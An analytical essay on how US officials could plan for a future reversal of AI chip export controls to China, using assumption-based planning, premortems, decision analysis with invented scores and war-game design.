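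The defence is also weaker when the plan has to outlast current policy. Holding export controls fixed is reasonable in a game about one week in the Taiwan Strait. But the 2022 process was meant to prepare for the arrival of AGI, which could have been many years away, and a presidential election was due in 2024. American AI policy has since become even less stable. In December 2025 the White House was working to block AI regulation, but by the following May it was softening its position in response to a public backlash, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Trump pivots towards AI regulation*. The administration also wanted the world to use American AI, but then directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its latest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that these two policies fit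 together badly. An exercise that took six months to prepare could have started from a policy that was no longer in force.

Finally, the comparison with an experiment fails if the adversary can influence the policy the organisers hold fixed. Sullivan told The Verge that Beijing tried to do this by hyping the release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025, to persuade people in the West that export controls could not work. China can also threaten to cut off rare earths. Sullivan told The Wire China that by advertising its fear of this, Washington had taught Beijing that such threats might even win concessions. A Chinese team that wanted better chips might therefore put most of its effort into getting the controls lifted, through threats, propaganda or the offer of a trade deal. If the organisers rule that the controls must stay, they remove what may be China's best move.

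## How to plan for a reversal of one's own policy

Planners can prepare for a reversal without predicting it. They can find the policies an existing plan depends on and work out what they would do if one of those policies ended. RAND researchers developed a method for this around 1990. The US Army was then planning up to 30 years ahead, and the end of the Cold War had shown the risk of basing such plans on current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps.

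### Assumption-based planning

Planners begin by listing the assumptions behind the plan. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's actions or plans. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it proved false. Organisations seldom write down everything they assume, so planners read the documents and talk to the people who drafted them. For each choice in the plan, they ask what would have to be true for it to be right.

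The researchers found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine. The drafters had stated 15 of them, but in the sample the researchers published, only the unstated ones were arguably important. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

The second step is to decide which assumptions could fail before the plan ends. For example, the Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That could have changed because of an invasion, a European request to leave, American public opinion or the disappearance of the Soviet threat. The threat did disappear, although planners would not have picked that as the most likely cause. To get experts away from current trends, the researchers asked them to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. The experts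 could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job was. Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may be better at this step than people who know the organisation well.

Planners then choose signposts, which are events that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less safe. The last two steps are to define shaping actions and hedging actions. Shaping actions make the assumption less likely to fail, or more likely if the planners would welcome the failure. Hedging actions prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend describing a world in which the assumption has already failed and planning again for that world.

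Royal Dutch Shell reasoned similarly about a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The investment depended on high gas prices, which could fall if European countries dropped their informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners described a future in which the Soviet Union reformed and opened to the West, and named Mikhail Gorbachev as a possible leader. The company worked to reduce the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

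Dewar and colleagues take this story from Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at Shell and had an incentive to remember its successes. They concede that nobody could prove in the short term that their own method works, and suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. Parts of the Army did find it useful, but that doesn't show that it improved their decisions.

### The chip controls as an assumption

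In 2022, the assumption about chips would have been roughly that the United States would keep refusing to sell China its best AI chips until AGI arrived. This assumption was clearly important, because if it was false, officials would have had to revise their estimate of how fast China could move and what they were asking of allies.

Officials using the method could still have left it off their list, because Dewar and colleagues were mainly interested in conditions that the Army could do little about, and export controls seem to be entirely up to the US government. But the people in the Situation Room did not control what a later president would do, or even what their own president might agree to with Beijing. They needed to treat future American policy as an outside event, much like a Chinese decision.

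The table applies the remaining steps to four ways in which the controls could fail.

| Possible failure | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president trades the controls for a deal with China | The controls appear on a summit agenda | Put a minimum restriction into law | Agree with allies which of their own controls they would keep |
| A chipmaker persuades the government to loosen them | The White House opposes new limits in Congress | Help the company find other customers | Draft conditions for any sales |
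| China threatens to cut off rare earths | China introduces new export licences | Develop other suppliers | Build a stockpile |
| Allies stop cooperating | Their companies resume sales of restricted machines | Negotiate common rules | Prepare for a faster Chinese chip industry |

Nobody can do all of this at once, so Dewar and colleagues offer a test for what to do now. An action can wait if planners expect enough warning to carry it out in time, or if they could carry it out quickly after the assumption fails. Leaders should consider taking all other actions in the near term.

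In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign to remove an earlier export-control measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Officials who followed that fight had some warning of the H200 decision, though probably only weeks. That was enough time to draft conditions for sales but far too little to develop a new source of rare earths, so that work had to start before any warning appeared.

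Summits make poor signposts, since Trump loosened the controls after his 2025 truce with Xi and tightened them after their meeting in September 2026.

Some Chinese companies already hedge against changes in American policy. In November 2026 they were trying to rent Nvidia computing power outside China because they feared tighter rules, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The US rule on rented chips took effect about a week later.

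### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem is quicker and makes it less embarrassing to raise doubts. The leader briefs the team on a plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially ones they would normally think it unwise to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan.

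Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) gives two examples close to the missing scenario of 2022. One executive said a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired. Another blamed a government agency's revised policies.

In 2022, Sullivan could have asked his team to imagine that it was 2026 and the chip controls had collapsed, and to write down why. Somebody would very probably have written "new president". A junior official who would never have sent him a memo about that could have said it safely, because Sullivan would have asked for reasons his policy had failed.

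Researchers have tested premortems more directly than assumption-based planning, but the best-known statistic about premortems is misleading. Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the 1989 experiment behind this claim gave about 30 per cent more reasons, and that the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons.

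In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop (2018) found that premortems did better than brainstorming on three tests. In a related experiment that Collins describes, randomly assigned teams of experienced managers and engineers (101 people in all) had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel judged more of the premortem teams' risks to be both creative and plausible. Those teams were also better at finding serious risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise, the skill that planners needed in 2022.

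*Improving Planning* reports a trial in which 52 Army cadets, working in teams, planned and carried out field exercises. The teams committed fewer fouls and became less fixated when they used premortems, and they took no longer. Later experiments compared premortems with imagining the worst case. One found no significant difference in the number of reasons people gave, but premortems did better in another.

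People who identify a risk may not act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies, with 2,345 participants, in which premortems made people less overconfident but more inclined to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Participants who did a premortem did no more than the others to improve their results. Officials discussing the chip controls could similarly blame a future president for the reversal without asking whether their own reliance on executive authority had made it easier. Someone therefore has to turn the list of risks into hedges and assign each hedge to a named person.

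### Choosing between two plans

Suppose officials must choose between two plans. The scores and odds in this example are invented. Plan A relies heavily on the chip controls and scores 10 if they last but only 2 if a president rolls them back. Plan B puts more effort into American research and crisis preparations that would be useful either way. It scores 7 if the controls last and 6 if they do not.

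Let p be the chance that the controls last. Plan A has the better average score if

10p + 2(1 − p) > 7p + 6(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Officials do not have to agree on an exact probability. One who thinks the chance is 65 per cent and another who thinks it is 95 per cent should both choose plan A.

The choice between the plans also depends on how many years they cover. If there is a 10 per cent chance of reversal each year, the controls have a 66 per cent chance of lasting four years (0.9⁴) and a 53 per cent chance of lasting six (0.9⁶). Plan A is therefore better over four years and plan B over six. Two officials who agree on the chance of reversal could still need different plans if one expects AGI sooner.

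An official who distrusts all such probabilities can compare regrets instead. Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best score possible in the same circumstances. If the controls last, plan B scores 3 less than plan A. If they are rolled back, plan A scores 4 less than plan B. Plan B therefore has the smaller maximum regret, but this depends on the scores. If plan A scored 3.5 after a rollback, its maximum regret would be 2.5, which is smaller than plan B's.

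Analysts use robust decision making to extend this kind of comparison to many uncertainties. They run each plan through a computer model under many different assumptions and identify the conditions in which it fails. They then look for a plan that does reasonably well under most of the assumptions. Often this is an adaptive plan, in which an organisation starts on one course and decides beforehand what would make it switch. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to the mix of munitions that the US military should buy, and *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* applies it to pollution control. Both are demonstrations, so they provide little evidence on whether the method improves officials' decisions.

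In the chip example, officials could look for a third plan, plan C, which adds some hedges to plan A. It scores one point lower than plan A if the controls last and three points higher if they do not.

| Plan | Controls last | Controls rolled back | Average over four years | Average over six years | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, relies on the controls | 10 | 2 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4 |
| B, relies on them less | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 3 |
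| C, plan A with hedges | 9 | 5 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 1 |

Plan C has the best average when the chance that the policy continues is between 33 and 75 per cent. It does so well because its hedges have small downsides, but real hedges might have larger ones or save less.

The yearly risk of 10 per cent is also higher than most people would have thought reasonable in 2022. If a forecaster had then put the chance of a rollback within five years at 20 per cent, plan A would still have had the best average over that period. But if the risk had stayed the same for the next five years, the controls would have had only a 64 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and plan C would have been better. A planner in late 2026, after several changes of course in two years, should assume a much higher risk.

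### Putting a reversal into the game

Officials can use a war game to find out how much of a plan would survive a rollback, which is only assumed in the invented scores. In the first turn, Blue writes its plan, makes promises to allies and gives orders to companies. A separate team plays a chipmaker with a sales target. It can lobby the president and Congress and talk to Beijing.

A new president then takes office. Someone who was absent for the first turn should play this role, so that nobody has to argue against their own earlier position. The new president's written instructions should include sensible reasons for loosening the controls, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American software. Some of the old team stay on as officials and have to brief the new president. The president may still keep the controls, and in some games probably will.

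The organisers could instead undo Blue's policy in the second turn, whatever the players want. They would learn nothing about how a reversal comes about, but every group would have to deal with one. Blue might get half an hour to decide which parts of the plan still stand and what to tell the Japanese and Dutch governments. Players would then say what they wished they had done in the first turn. Lamparth and colleagues used a similar override in their game, where the simulated president fired an AI weapon even though some players had advised against it.

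If half the groups kept the controls, the organisers could compare results and estimate how much the reversal weakens the plan. With only a dozen groups, they could detect only a very large difference. They should also tell players that the reversal is part of the design, or some will leave believing the game is evidence that a reversal is likely.

Somebody still has to propose the reversal. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes a similar difficulty with the Pentagon's common planning scenarios. All the services have to approve them, and once they have, nobody wants to reopen the argument. A standing rule could help. For each exercise, the organisers would draw one reversal of American policy by lot from a list, so that no official would have to suggest it.

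If even that is too sensitive, outsiders can run the game, as the Brennan Center did with its exercises about an authoritarian president. Outsiders lack classified information and cannot make the government act on the results, but officials could attend as observers and take the lessons back. Allied governments, such as those of Japan or the Netherlands, may be even better sponsors, because a change in American policy is an ordinary foreign risk for them and their officials can study it without questioning their own ministers' decisions.

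Outsiders may also keep the work going longer. Popper writes that governments set up foresight offices with much fanfare and then let them decline or abolish them in a reorganisation. The surviving offices do work that other parts of the organisation have come to want.

### Making a policy harder to undo

Officials can also try to reduce the risk of a reversal. If a law halved the yearly risk in the example to 5 per cent, the controls would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting six years, and plan A would beat plan B over that period too.

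Congress was close to passing one such law in December 2026, the defence bill's ban on Blackwell-class chip sales for at least 18 months. Lawmakers had been working on the export-control bills for months, and criticism of Nvidia's leadership around a Senate hearing helped persuade them to act. Supporters of a policy should have a draft ready, because they can't predict when Congress will want one.

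An eighteen-month ban is short for this purpose. If it began at the end of 2026, it might expire in mid-2028, before the next president takes office in January 2029, so it would bind the president who signed it more than his successor. The Chip Security Act, in the same package, would require companies to track the location of advanced chips. This could work as a hedge, since officials would need even more to know where the chips were if a president allowed more sales.

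Laws also have drawbacks. A fixed performance limit goes out of date as chips improve, and Congress may be slow to change it. A ban also takes away something the president could offer China in a crisis, when he might badly need its cooperation. Beijing has already objected to the bills and could retaliate. A reluctant administration can enforce a law weakly. In November 2026 lawmakers criticised the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

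Agreements with allies make a reversal more damaging in a different way. Japan and the Netherlands have their own controls on chip-making machines, which stay in place when Washington approves more chip sales. But allies want something in return for joining, and Washington may have to accept weaker rules than it would write alone. If a president breaks the agreement anyway, the United States loses its allies' trust as well as the policy. In the example, an agreement could make plan A more likely to score 10 but reduce its score after a rollback to less than 2.

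### Is it obstruction?

An elected president is entitled to change his predecessor's policies, and voters may have chosen him to do so. Officials who have spent years preparing for the change can appear to have been preparing to resist it.

This objection is serious when officials take shaping actions in secret or at the last minute. Last-minute rules may also achieve little, as the Trump administration soon dropped the AI diffusion rule that Biden issued at the end of his term. An open vote in Congress is much easier to defend, because members of Congress have also won elections and a later Congress can repeal the law.

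Hedges need less defending, because new suppliers of rare earths and better intelligence on Chinese AI would be at least as useful to a president who loosened the controls as to one who kept them. Officials could ask whether they would willingly give the whole file to the next president's transition team. If they would rather hide it, they are probably planning to obstruct the new president. Under Dewar and colleagues' method, planners only propose actions and leaders choose among them, so a new president could cancel any hedge he disliked.

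Signposts are more awkward because some of the earliest ones would be a candidate's own statements. If White House staff kept a file on what the president's opponent said about China, they would invite the charge of using the government to help a campaign. Dewar and colleagues point out that planners do not have to watch every signpost themselves. A think tank could follow the candidates' public statements without raising the same suspicion.

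Planners can also show good faith by examining both policies. Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, in *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, used assumption-based planning to compare rival approaches to another emotionally charged subject. For chips, officials could list what would have to be true for controlled sales to work, and do the same for a ban. The new president's staff would then inherit an analysis of their own policy, including how it might fail.

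### Do hedges weaken the policy?

If Beijing learns that Washington is preparing for the end of the controls, it has more reason to hold out, and allies have less reason to give up sales for a policy that Washington itself seems to doubt. If news of plan C's hedges raised the yearly risk of a rollback from 10 to 15 per cent, plan C would average 7.1 over four years, slightly less than the 7.2 of an unhedged plan A. Over six years it would average 6.5, still better than plan A's 6.3 but no better than plan B.

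Officials can lessen this problem by choosing hedges that also have another purpose. Beijing could infer little about the future of the controls from American spending on research or a search for rare earths outside China. A written agreement with the Dutch about what to do if Washington gave up its controls would reveal far more. If it leaked, it could help bring about the reversal, so officials might do better to let a think tank work through that case in public, as one possibility among several.
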